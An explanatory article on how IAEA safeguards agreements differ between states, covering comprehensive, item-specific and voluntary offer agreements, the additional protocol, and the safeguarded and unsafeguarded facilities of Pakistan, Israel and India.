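# Unequal coverage of IAEA nuclear safeguards, and whether an AI enforcer could exempt the leading powers

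## How nuclear safeguards rest on agreements with each state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to keep track of nuclear material and equipment. Nearly every state accepts safeguards in some form, but how much each has agreed to varies widely, depending mostly on its position under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises five states as having nuclear weapons and forbids every other member to acquire them.

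Japan is a treaty member without nuclear weapons (a "non-nuclear-weapon state"), and safeguards cover all of its nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors are at some sites almost permanently. In *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)*, the Japanese diplomat 清水 (2026) described a laboratory that Japan and the agency jointly run at Rokkasho, a plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

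India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. It has agreed to safeguards on a list of facilities and materials, and the IAEA has no right to inspect anything else.

The United States, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, has volunteered a list of civilian facilities from which the IAEA may select some to inspect. Its weapons complex is not on the list. According to a Japan Atomic Energy Agency bulletin, the IAEA had only ten selected facilities under safeguards in 2024 across all five nuclear-weapon states. In the same year, it carried out checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. Commercial power reactors in Japan therefore have IAEA inspectors and cameras, which reactors of much the same design in the United States usually lack.

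### What inspectors do

The core of the work resembles an audit. The operator of a plant records every batch of nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the state sends reports drawn from those records to Vienna. From time to time the operator takes stock. If PB is the stock at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock at the end, then the "material unaccounted for" is

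MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

The result is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether these causes explain the whole gap. They compare the books with the reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation, and send samples to a laboratory. The agency's threshold for plutonium is only eight kilograms, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb.

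Seals and cameras preserve the results between visits, so inspectors do not need to remeasure a container with an intact seal. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the work done in 2025, which included nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 seals checked and over 2,800 commercial satellite images bought. These measures make it more likely that other governments will find out in time to react if a government takes its own plutonium, but they do not physically prevent it from doing so.

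### The Statute and the treaty

The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, entered into force in July 1957, when the United States and other suppliers had begun to export reactors and fuel under programmes such as Atoms for Peace. The drafters worried that this help might be misused. Article II, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance given through it does not further any military purpose.

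The power to run safeguards comes from Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute, and the documents collected in NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) show how narrow it is. The agency may safeguard what it supplies or supervises itself. Otherwise, it may act only at the request of the parties to a deal between states, or of a single state that wants safeguards on its own activities. IAEA membership alone does not give inspectors access to a state's facilities. The provisions of the agency's 1960s rulebook, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, bind a state only once a safeguards agreement is in force, and only so far as that agreement incorporates them. If a country built a reactor by itself and fuelled it with its own uranium, the Statute gave inspectors no access unless the government invited them.

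Once a state has agreed to safeguards, Article XII of the Statute allows the agency to examine the design of plants, require records and reports, and send inspectors, so far as the agreement makes each power relevant. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who heads the agency and passes the report to its Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can call on the state to correct the breach. It can also cut off assistance, ask for supplied material back, and suspend the state's rights as a member. It must report the breach to the United Nations Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold permanent seats and vetoes. The Council or individual governments decide on any stronger measures, such as sanctions.

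The NPT turned this invitation into a duty for most states. Under Article III, each non-nuclear-weapon state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere, and to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if safeguards will apply to the nuclear material involved. This is one reason a country that has refused the treaty may still have some safeguarded plants. Article III does not require safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states' own facilities.

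A state's safeguards obligations depend on whether it counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX.3 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty does not name these states, but only the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia took), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so by then, with China's first test in 1964. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel has never acknowledged having weapons. As the treaty stands, each of these three could join only by giving up any weapons it has and accepting safeguards on all its nuclear material. A nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its whole arsenal would still meet the definition.

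The treaty duty to accept safeguards does not lead to inspections until the state has concluded its own agreement with the IAEA. Article III allows about eighteen months for this once talks begin. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, four states without nuclear arms still had no such agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan had not joined the NPT, but the other three had been members for decades and were very late. None of the four has a significant nuclear industry, so the practical danger is slight, but their cases show that a state must consent twice, first by joining the treaty and then by bringing an agreement into force.

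### Three types of agreement

The IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements* and *Safeguards agreements* describe the three types of agreement now in use. The numbers of states in the last row come from *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a summary of the agency's results for 2025 by the secretariat of Japan's nuclear regulator (原子力規制庁).

| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Item-specific agreement | Voluntary offer agreement |
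|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Non-nuclear-weapon states, and members of regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | India, Pakistan and Israel | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| What it covers | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Only the facilities, material and equipment specified | Nuclear material in facilities that the state has offered and the IAEA has selected |
| Who chooses the items | No one; the state must declare everything in peaceful use | The state, often under conditions set by a foreign supplier | The state draws up the list and the IAEA picks from it |
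| What the state may not do | Divert material to nuclear explosives | Use the items for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose | Withdraw material except as the agreement provides |
| Whether material can leave safeguards | On export, when used up, or for a military use other than explosives | On conditions in the agreement, such as return to the supplier or substitution | Yes, under the terms of the agreement |
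| States | 182, not counting North Korea | 3 | 5 |

An item-specific agreement is stricter than a comprehensive one on the items it covers, because it rules out every military purpose, while a comprehensive agreement rules out only explosives. A non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive agreement may therefore take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency and the material returns to safeguards when it goes back to peaceful use. The drafters allowed this around 1970 because several industrial countries wanted to keep the option of naval reactors.

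The difference in breadth matters far more. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material in question, so it can examine whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. Completeness is hardly an issue for India, Pakistan and Israel, because their agreements cover only what is on the list. In the nuclear-weapon states, the agency checks only that material in the selected facilities stays in peaceful use or is withdrawn as the agreement allows, and a state that openly runs a weapons programme has little reason to divert that material.

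Even a comprehensive safeguards agreement can involve little checking. Since 1971 states with little or no nuclear material have been able to add a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the agreement. The original protocol exempts a state from reporting its initial stock of nuclear material and suspends the agency's right to verify anything there. In 2005 the Board offered a revised text that restores the most important of these provisions. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that at 30 June 2025, 86 states were using the revised text and 13 still had the original, and that the agency no longer draws yearly conclusions for those 13. Saudi Arabia gave up its original protocol in the twelve months before that date, having kept it while planning a nuclear power programme.

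A comprehensive agreement also lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Other governments dispute whether its withdrawal was valid, but the IAEA has no inspectors in the country.

### The additional protocol

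Iraq exposed a weakness in the comprehensive agreement that was unrelated to exemptions. An audit of declared material, however careful, cannot by itself reveal material that a state has not declared. Iraq was a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive agreement in force, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found that the accounts balanced. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the earlier inspectors had been checking the declared fuel.

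According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, two cases besides Iraq also convinced states that the agency needed more tools. South Africa disclosed that it had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and North Korea failed to give accurate declarations and then to cooperate. In North Korea, unlike in Iraq, the agency did suspect something, and in 1993 it used an existing power, the special inspection, to request access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused. The agency had long been legally entitled to look for undeclared material, but it lacked routine information about where to look and a way to visit sites without, in effect, publicly accusing the state.

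The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to supply both. A state that adopts it in full must tell the agency about much more than nuclear material:

- uranium mines, and research on the fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is present;
- factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, and exports of specialised equipment;
- every building on a nuclear site, whatever its use.

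Inspectors may then visit such places to check, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces and have the dust analysed, which may reveal enrichment done there years before. Their right of access is wide, but the agency needs a reason within the terms of the protocol, and the state may shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

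The additional protocol is a separate agreement that each state is free to decline, and its terms also depend on which of the three types of safeguards agreement the state has. The IAEA explains that a state with a comprehensive agreement that chooses the protocol must accept all of it. States with item-specific or voluntary offer agreements may choose which measures to accept. Japan's protocol can therefore differ greatly from that of the United States or India, though the statistics count each as one protocol.

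Iran's record shows how much safeguards depend on a state's continuing consent. Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003 and applied it until February 2006, but did not ratify it. It resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped again in February 2021. Each time Iran stopped, the agency lost much of its ability to monitor anything beyond declared material, which it could still inspect because Iran's comprehensive agreement remained in force.

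### The count of agreements

By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at 30 June 2025, and 144 of those also had additional protocols in force. The total excludes Taiwan, where the IAEA also applies safeguards. A June 2026 summary by the secretariat of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (原子力規制庁), covering all of 2025, counts 190 states because it leaves out North Korea, where the IAEA carried out no safeguards work. The two counts otherwise agree. Inspectors did not visit all 191 states with agreements, so Xinhua's report of verifications "in 191 states" is imprecise.

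Of the 144 protocols, 138 belong to states with comprehensive agreements and are therefore complete. The other six belong to the five nuclear-weapon states and India, each of which negotiated its own version. The 47 states without a protocol in force include Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The remaining 44 have comprehensive agreements, and in mid-2025 they included Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, all of which run research reactors or larger nuclear programmes. Eleven of these 44 still operated the original small quantities protocol, which suspends the agency's right to verify anything there, according to the 2025 summary by the Secretariat of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. In the other 33, the agency has the right to check what the state declares, although in Iran it could not verify the material at some facilities hit by the military attacks of June 2025. The agency is much less able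 to find what these 33 states have not declared than it would be with an additional protocol.

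## How item-specific safeguards work, and what they cover in Pakistan and Israel

The item-specific agreements of Pakistan and Israel follow INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, a 1960s IAEA rulebook whose full text is in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Board of Governors adopted the main part in 1965, before the NPT existed. It added procedures in 1966 for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, and in 1968 for plants that convert uranium or make fuel. It added none for enrichment plants, although the rulebook lists them among the facilities that a state can submit to safeguards.

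### What brings an item under safeguards

Under Paragraph 15, which follows the Statute, safeguards can begin with an IAEA project, a joint request from the parties to a deal (such as Israel and the United States made in the 1960s), or a state's own submission. In each case, the state's agreement with the agency identifies what is covered.

Even when a state appears to request safeguards on its own, a foreign supplier has usually required them. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a technical study of the types of agreement, explains that a state may submit a plant it built itself, but that the items usually come from another country. The seller makes safeguards a condition of the sale, and the buyer then asks the IAEA for an agreement. Pakistan's agreements for its Chinese power reactors are of this kind.

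Paragraph 82 defines the central promise of every such agreement. The state undertakes not to use "certain items" in a way that would "further any military purpose", and the agency gains the right to observe whether it complies. Because the promise covers only the items listed, a state breaks it by making plutonium for a bomb in a listed reactor, but not by building a second, unlisted reactor next door and making the plutonium there. The rulebook does not require the state to tell the agency that the second reactor exists.

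The phrase "any military purpose" once left some room for argument, because several governments were interested in nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals, and India described its 1974 test as peaceful. In February 1975 the Director General told the Board that the undertaking also ruled out using safeguarded items to develop, make or test a nuclear explosive of any kind. Many later agreements ban this explicitly.

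### The inventory

The agency keeps an inventory for each agreement, and the IAEA study describes it as having three parts. The Main Part holds the items the state first submitted and any plutonium or enriched uranium it later produces in or with them. Some agreements also cover supplied know-how, and under those the Main Part also includes any plant the state builds from imported designs.

The Subsidiary Part lists facilities that the state has not submitted but that are storing, using or processing material from the Main Part. A home-built reprocessing plant is listed from when safeguarded fuel arrives until the last of that material has gone. Inspectors can therefore gain temporary access to a plant that is normally closed to them. The Inactive Part lists material that is exempt from safeguards or for which the agency has suspended them.

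Paragraph 57 limits the number of routine inspections of a reactor each year according to the material it holds, the amount that passes through it in a year or the amount it could produce in a year, whichever is largest. These amounts are measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, while enriched uranium counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A research reactor with 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent holds about 3.5 effective kilograms, which allows one routine inspection a year. If the amount exceeds 60 effective kilograms, inspectors have access at all times. A power reactor with 70 tonnes of fuel enriched to 4 percent holds 112. Inspectors may also make a special inspection if a report from the state or an unforeseen event calls for one, but only of items under safeguards.

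### From an imported reactor to separated plutonium

Suppose a state imports a reactor whose supplier insists on safeguards. The state fuels the reactor with natural uranium from its own mines. It also has a reprocessing plant that it built without help and never submitted to safeguards.

The home-mined uranium is outside safeguards while it is in storage. It comes under safeguards once the operator loads it into the imported reactor, because paragraph 19(d) covers any nuclear material that a state produces, processes or uses in a listed facility. During irradiation some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which paragraph 19(d) also covers. The state has to report how much plutonium the reactor produces, and inspectors can compare that figure with the reactor's operating records.

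Say the spent fuel contains 5 kilograms of plutonium and the operator sends it to the home-built reprocessing plant. The plant now enters the Subsidiary Part of the inventory. Under a special arrangement in Annex I of the rulebook, the state and the agency may agree that inspectors stay in the fuel storage area until the operator moves safeguarded fuel further into the plant. The operator should measure and process this fuel separately if possible. If it must be processed with fuel from an unlisted reactor, safeguards procedures cover the whole run. Afterwards the state and the agency agree which part of the output stays under safeguards. If the other fuel also contained 5 kilograms of plutonium, about 5 kilograms of the output would stay under safeguards, less an allowance for losses. The inspectors then leave and have no right to return for a run that uses only fuel from the unlisted reactor.

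The separated plutonium remains under safeguards wherever the state takes it within the country. If the leftover uranium was under safeguards only because it was used in the imported reactor, paragraph 26(b) releases it once it has left the reactor and the plutonium has been removed.

If the state makes the plutonium into fuel for a home-built reactor, safeguards extend to some or all of the new plutonium produced there. If at least 30 percent of the readily fissionable material in the reactor was already under safeguards, all the new plutonium is covered. Below 30 percent, paragraph 23 covers only the same percentage of the new plutonium. For example, if 20 percent of the material was under safeguards and the reactor produces 10 kilograms of new plutonium, 2 kilograms are covered.

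Now suppose the state builds a copy of the imported reactor entirely by itself, under an agreement that does not cover know-how. It uses uranium from the same mines and sends the spent fuel to the same reprocessing plant. Paragraph 19 does not apply because no listed item is involved. The state files no reports, inspectors see nothing, and using the plutonium in weapons would not breach the agreement. The same plant could therefore produce plutonium under permanent safeguards and, a month later, identical plutonium that the state may use for any purpose.

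Item-specific safeguards give the supplier some assurance that what it supplied is not being used to make bombs, but they were never meant to limit how many bombs the buyer makes elsewhere. A state with its own unlisted reactors also has little reason to cheat in the listed ones, where it would risk discovery and the loss of foreign fuel.

### How material leaves safeguards

The rulebook has several ways of releasing material, most of them with tight limits.

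| Route | When it applies | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption on request (paragraph 21) | The state asks for it | 1 kilogram of plutonium, or an equivalent amount of enriched uranium, in the whole country at any time; 10 tonnes of natural uranium |
| Exemption for small reactors (paragraph 22) | The reactor makes no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, or has less than 3 megawatts of thermal power | Reactors exempt because of their low power may not exceed 6 megawatts in total |
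| Suspension (paragraph 24) | Material goes elsewhere for processing, testing or research, with the agency's approval | 1 effective kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium at any time |
| Suspension against a substitute (paragraph 25) | Spent fuel goes for reprocessing | The state must put other material under safeguards for the period |
| Substitution (paragraph 26(d)) | The agency agrees to a swap | The new material must match the old in quantity and quality |
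| Termination (paragraph 26) | The material returns to its supplier, is used up or becomes practically irrecoverable, or the agreement expires | Depends on the reason |

Exemption and simple suspension release too little material from safeguards to matter much on their own. The one-kilogram limit for plutonium is an eighth of the agency's threshold for one bomb.

A state can substitute any amount of plutonium, but doing so does not reduce the stock under safeguards. If the 5 kilograms of plutonium in the example contain 4 kilograms of readily fissionable isotopes, the state can remove that plutonium from safeguards only by replacing it with unsafeguarded plutonium that contains at least 4 kilograms of those isotopes, in a similar or higher concentration. A state with an unlisted reactor could thus exchange plutonium from that reactor for plutonium from an imported reactor, but it would have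 no more for weapons than before.

A separate rule on reprocessing lets a state remove plutonium in spent fuel from safeguards for up to six months. In exchange, the state must place under safeguards uranium enriched to at least 90 percent, with as much uranium-235 by weight as there is plutonium. Uranium this enriched is also suitable for weapons, so the state gives up the use of one bomb material while it has the other. After six months, or when reprocessing ends if that is sooner, the plutonium goes back under safeguards and the uranium comes out.

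### How long the agreements last

Expiry was the most serious of these ways for safeguards to end. Some early agreements ran for a fixed number of years, and paragraph 26(f) ends safeguards on material when the agreement covering it expires. A buyer could in principle have waited for that date and then used an imported reactor as it liked, subject only to any promises it had made to the supplier.

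In 1973 the Board agreed that future agreements of this type should last as long as the state uses the items. It also agreed that safeguards on supplied nuclear material, and on plutonium made with supplied items, should continue until the agency ends them under the conditions in the rulebook. Under such an agreement, the plutonium in a reactor's spent fuel therefore stays under safeguards even after the reactor shuts down.

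A comprehensive agreement is less permanent, because it ends if the state leaves the NPT. Pakistan is not an NPT member, and leaving the treaty would not release a state from an item-specific agreement written on the 1973 terms. Some NPT members had item-specific agreements before they joined. Their comprehensive agreements suspend those older agreements instead of cancelling them, so in principle safeguards on the original items would resume if the state left the treaty.

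Some governments want to extend this permanence to all nuclear material that states acquire as NPT members. In 2025 the Vienna Group of Ten, mostly European states, proposed that material a member acquired for peaceful use should stay under IAEA or equivalent safeguards after the member withdraws (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2026*). Brazil and many non-aligned countries regard withdrawal as a treaty right and have opposed stricter conditions on it.

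### Pakistan

Pakistan has built up its safeguards agreements one import at a time. The earliest, for a research reactor project that the IAEA assisted, took effect on 5 March 1962, according to the agency's register of the country's agreements, *Pakistan, Islamic Republic of*. Canada supplied the first power reactor, at Karachi, and China has supplied every one since.

| Facility | Main supplier | Year of safeguards agreement |
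|---|---|---|
| PARR-1 research reactor, Rawalpindi | United States, through the IAEA | 1962 |
| Kanupp power reactor, Karachi | Canada | 1969 |
| PARR-2 research reactor, Rawalpindi | China | 1991 |
| Chashma-1 power reactor | China | 1993 |
| Chashma-2 power reactor | China | 2007 |
| Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 power reactors | China | 2011 |
| Kanupp-2 and Kanupp-3 power reactors, Karachi | China | 2017 |
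| Chashma-5 power reactor | China | Board approval in March 2026 |

The original Kanupp reactor shows how paragraph 19(d) works in practice. Canada cut off fuel supplies in 1976 after Pakistan refused to accept wider safeguards, and Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself. This fuel came under safeguards when it entered the Canadian-supplied reactor, but the factory that made it did not. The IAEA's facility list for 2023 includes no Pakistani plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment or reprocessing.

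The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, drawing on the IAEA's 2024 annual report, counts seven power reactors, two research reactors and one separate storage facility in Pakistan. The seven include Kanupp, which ran from 1972 to 2021 and is now permanently closed. A conference presentation by Saadullah describes a dry store for Kanupp's spent fuel at Karachi, open since 2019 with room for 36,288 fuel bundles, and a second store at Chashma, due to start operating in December 2026. The count does not identify the storage facility, which could be either of these stores because the IAEA also lists planned facilities.

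Chashma-5 is likely to bring the number of power reactors to eight. The Board unanimously approved its safeguards agreement on 4 March 2026, as Pakistan's foreign ministry announced in *IAEA Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement for Chashma Unit 5* (2026). Approval lets the agency conclude the agreement, but safeguards become binding only when it enters into force. Builders poured the first concrete in December 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*, and the ministry expects the 1,200-megawatt reactor to start operating by 2030. Other governments have disputed whether export rules allow China to sell Pakistan such reactors, but the safeguards on them are not in question.

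None of these agreements covers Pakistan's weapons programme. Pakistan has built four heavy-water reactors at Khushab in Punjab that produce plutonium for weapons. The first started up in 1998. Pakistan also enriches uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and separates plutonium at a plant near Rawalpindi. All of these sites are outside safeguards, and Pakistan breaks no agreement with the IAEA by running them.

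Chashma has both safeguarded and unsafeguarded facilities. France agreed in the 1970s to supply a reprocessing plant there under IAEA safeguards, then withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Analysts who have studied satellite images believe that Pakistan later completed a reprocessing plant at the site on its own. Inspectors visit the Chinese power reactors nearby, but the reprocessing plant is not on the agency's list of safeguarded facilities.

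Safeguards cover most of the plutonium that Pakistan produces, measured by weight. Its six working power reactors, all under safeguards, have a combined capacity of 3,530 megawatts, and reactors of that total size leave several hundred kilograms of plutonium a year in their spent fuel. The unsafeguarded Khushab reactors are much smaller and probably make a few tens of kilograms a year between them. That is enough for several bombs, and it is the plutonium that Pakistan separates for its arsenal. Placing more power reactors under safeguards does not give inspectors access to it.

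### Israel

Israel's list contains one facility, the IRR-1 research reactor at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv. The United States supplied it under a 1955 cooperation agreement, which required peaceful use and gave American officials the right to verify it. In 1965 the two governments signed an agreement with the IAEA to transfer verification to the agency. The agreement took effect on 15 June 1966, and the IAEA published it in *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1966).

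Israel promised not to use anything on the inventory for a military purpose. The United States made the same promise about any plutonium or similar material that Israel produced with American supplies and sent back. The United States, a nuclear-weapon state, thus accepted IAEA safeguards on a small part of its own stock, although the agreement let it put other material under safeguards instead.

The two governments had to report new American shipments to the agency, normally within two weeks of arrival, so that it could add them to the list. Plutonium made with listed items counted as listed as soon as it was produced, even before Israel reported it. Israel could ask the agency to leave out reactors with less than 3 megawatts of thermal power, but IRR-1, at 5 megawatts, was too large. While an item was on the list, the United States suspended its own right to inspect it. If the Board found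 that the agency could not apply safeguards to an item, that item came off the list and the United States regained that right.

The agreement was due to expire on 4 April 1975, and any party could end it earlier with six months' notice. Its successor, INFCIRC/249, entered into force on that date, and an addendum followed in April 1977. According to the 1989 IAEA study, the successor covered IRR-1 and some American heavy water.

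The same study lists a larger reactor, IRR-2, at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre near Dimona, which is outside safeguards. It uses natural uranium and heavy water, which together are well suited to making plutonium, and the study gives its power as 26 megawatts. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At 26 megawatts, it would make about 7 kilograms in 300 days, close to the IAEA's threshold for one bomb. Many analysts believe the reactor has run at well above that power. IRR-1 produces very little plutonium, because plutonium forms from uranium-238 and 93 percent of the uranium in IRR-1's fuel is uranium-235.

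The Dimona reactor was also imported. France supplied it in the late 1950s and early 1960s without requiring IAEA safeguards, and the NPT did not yet oblige anyone to require them. The IAEA inspects Soreq but not Dimona because the two suppliers set different terms.

Agreements of this type generally cover plutonium that a state makes with any supplied item, so if Israel had put the American heavy water into the Dimona reactor, at least some of the plutonium made there would probably have come under safeguards. Israel could avoid this by using only heavy water from elsewhere. *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) lists IAEA General Conference resolutions from 1988 onwards that call for safeguards on all nuclear activities in the Middle East, but Israel has not agreed to such safeguards.

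American scientists visited Dimona several times between 1961 and 1969, because successive presidents wanted assurance that Israel was not building a bomb. The two governments arranged the visits between themselves, and the scientists reported to Washington. They took short, guided tours, kept no running account of the fuel and left no seals or cameras behind. They did not find the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the site, described it to a British newspaper in 1986. The IAEA has never had the right to inspect the reactor.

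## India's division between civilian and military facilities

India's safeguards once expanded through imports, as Pakistan's have. The United States supplied two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, Canada helped build two in Rajasthan, and Russia contracted to build two at Kudankulam in the far south. Safeguards covered these reactors but almost nothing that India built by itself. Because of a 2005 deal with the United States, India now also accepts safeguards on reactors that it designed and built alone, and the Indian government chose which ones.

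### The 2005 deal and the separation plan

After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporters gradually stopped selling it reactors and uranium unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, which it refused to do. By the early 2000s India had more reactors than its mines could fuel. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh issued a joint statement intended to end this isolation. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush promised to seek changes in American law and an exception to the exporters' common guidelines, which the exporters granted in 2008. Singh promised to separate India's civilian facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, place them under safeguards and sign an additional protocol.

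The joint statement did not specify which facilities counted as civilian. Singh specified them in a separation plan, which the Indian foreign ministry published as *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). On 11 May, he added the names of the reactors and a timetable in *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006). India had 22 thermal power reactors (ordinary reactors that slow their neutrons down) in operation or under construction. Singh told the Parliament of India (2006) that India would offer 14 of them for safeguards between 2006 and 2014.

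The division was roughly the one India wanted. Singh had told parliament in February 2006 that the civilian reactors would make up 65 percent of thermal capacity, and the United States accepted that share, according to Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*.

The plan's guiding principles, which Outlook India reprinted, required the separation to be consistent with national security and not to harm India's long-term reactor programme. India also kept a facility off the civilian list if it was part of a larger complex of strategic importance, so the list omits some facilities that do no strategic work themselves. India put Narora on the civilian list but not Kaiga, although their reactors are of much the same design and size and both stations sell electricity to the public grid.

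### What lies on each side

The table combines the plan with the list of India's safeguarded facilities as of August 2020, taken from the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020).

| Group | Reactors | Total capacity | Date India listed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built or contracted with foreign suppliers before the deal | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 2,620 MW | 2009 |
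| Indian-built reactors offered under the plan | Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 1,760 MW | 2009 to 2014 |
| Kept outside | Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 | 2,400 MW | Not listed |
| Added since the plan | Kakrapar 3–4, Rajasthan 7–8, Kudankulam 3–4 | 4,800 MW | 2017 to 2019 |

India finished listing the 14 reactors on 12 December 2014, on schedule, and 20 reactors were on the list by August 2020. One of them, Rajasthan 1, has been shut for many years. The newest to start, Rajasthan 8, achieved its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026).

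The eight reactors outside safeguards are the same eight as in 2006. All use heavy water and natural uranium. India is extending the life of at least one, Kaiga 1, which restarted in November 2026 after a long refurbishment, according to World Nuclear News' *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (2026). Including Rajasthan 8, 75 percent of India's thermal capacity is now under safeguards (about 7,080 of 9,480 megawatts). The share has risen from 65 percent only because India has built new safeguarded reactors.

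A new Indian reactor is outside IAEA safeguards until India adds it to the safeguards list. In *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018), India's Department of Atomic Energy counted four unfinished reactors under safeguards and four outside. India added Rajasthan 7 and 8, then under construction, to the list a year later. The U.S. Department of State (2006) said the deal would place all future civilian thermal and breeder reactors under safeguards, but India decides which future reactors are civilian and can therefore keep any of them outside.

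Besides the eight power reactors, India kept these outside:

- Dhruva, a research reactor near Mumbai that makes plutonium for weapons, and CIRUS, an older one on the same site that India closed at the end of 2010;
- its enrichment plants, which make fuel for nuclear submarines among other things;
- its reprocessing plants, none of which appears on the 2020 list;
- its breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, near Chennai.

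India's negotiators fought hardest over breeder reactors. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it burns by surrounding its core with a "blanket" of uranium that turns into plutonium. India has little uranium but a lot of thorium, and its planners want to use breeders to move from uranium to thorium. According to a commentary published by Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, the head of the Department of Atomic Energy accused the United States of "shifting the goalposts" by asking for safeguards on breeders. The negotiators reportedly settled on leaving the prototype breeder outside safeguards and building later civilian breeders separately.

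That prototype, designed to generate 500 megawatts, achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to India's Press Information Bureau. It runs on plutonium from the spent fuel of heavy-water reactors. For the breeder to stay outside safeguards, that plutonium has to come from unsafeguarded reactors, because inspectors would have to monitor any safeguarded plutonium used in it. India therefore has a practical reason to keep the eight power reactors off the list, even if it never makes weapons material in them.

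### Why the IAEA counts eleven power reactors

The IAEA counted 11 power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two separate storage facilities under safeguards in India at the end of 2024. Hiroshima for Peace gives the same figures for the end of 2022. India's list of August 2020 has 29 entries: 20 reactors, seven parts of fuel plants and two storage facilities.

The two counts probably cover the same places but group them differently. India lists six workshops at its Nuclear Fuel Complex in Hyderabad. Three handle natural uranium and three are used to produce enriched fuel, so the IAEA may well count them as two plants. The plant at Kota in Rajasthan would bring the total to three.

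India's 20 listed reactors form ten pairs. If the agency counts each pair as one facility, that leaves only one facility in its total unaccounted for. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an index of the list's revisions, records another addition, dated 13 January 2023, which could be an eleventh pair if India's notice reached the agency before the end of 2022. This is an inference, because the agency has not explained how it counts facilities. The lower number does not mean that India withdrew nine reactors.

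### The safeguards agreement

The agreement behind this list, INFCIRC/754, entered into force on 11 May 2009. Its procedures for inspections, exemptions and mixed batches of fuel closely follow the 1960s rulebook. The main change is how facilities come under safeguards. India has one agreement for all its civilian facilities instead of a new one for each import, and the annex that names them was blank when India signed (IAEA, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009).

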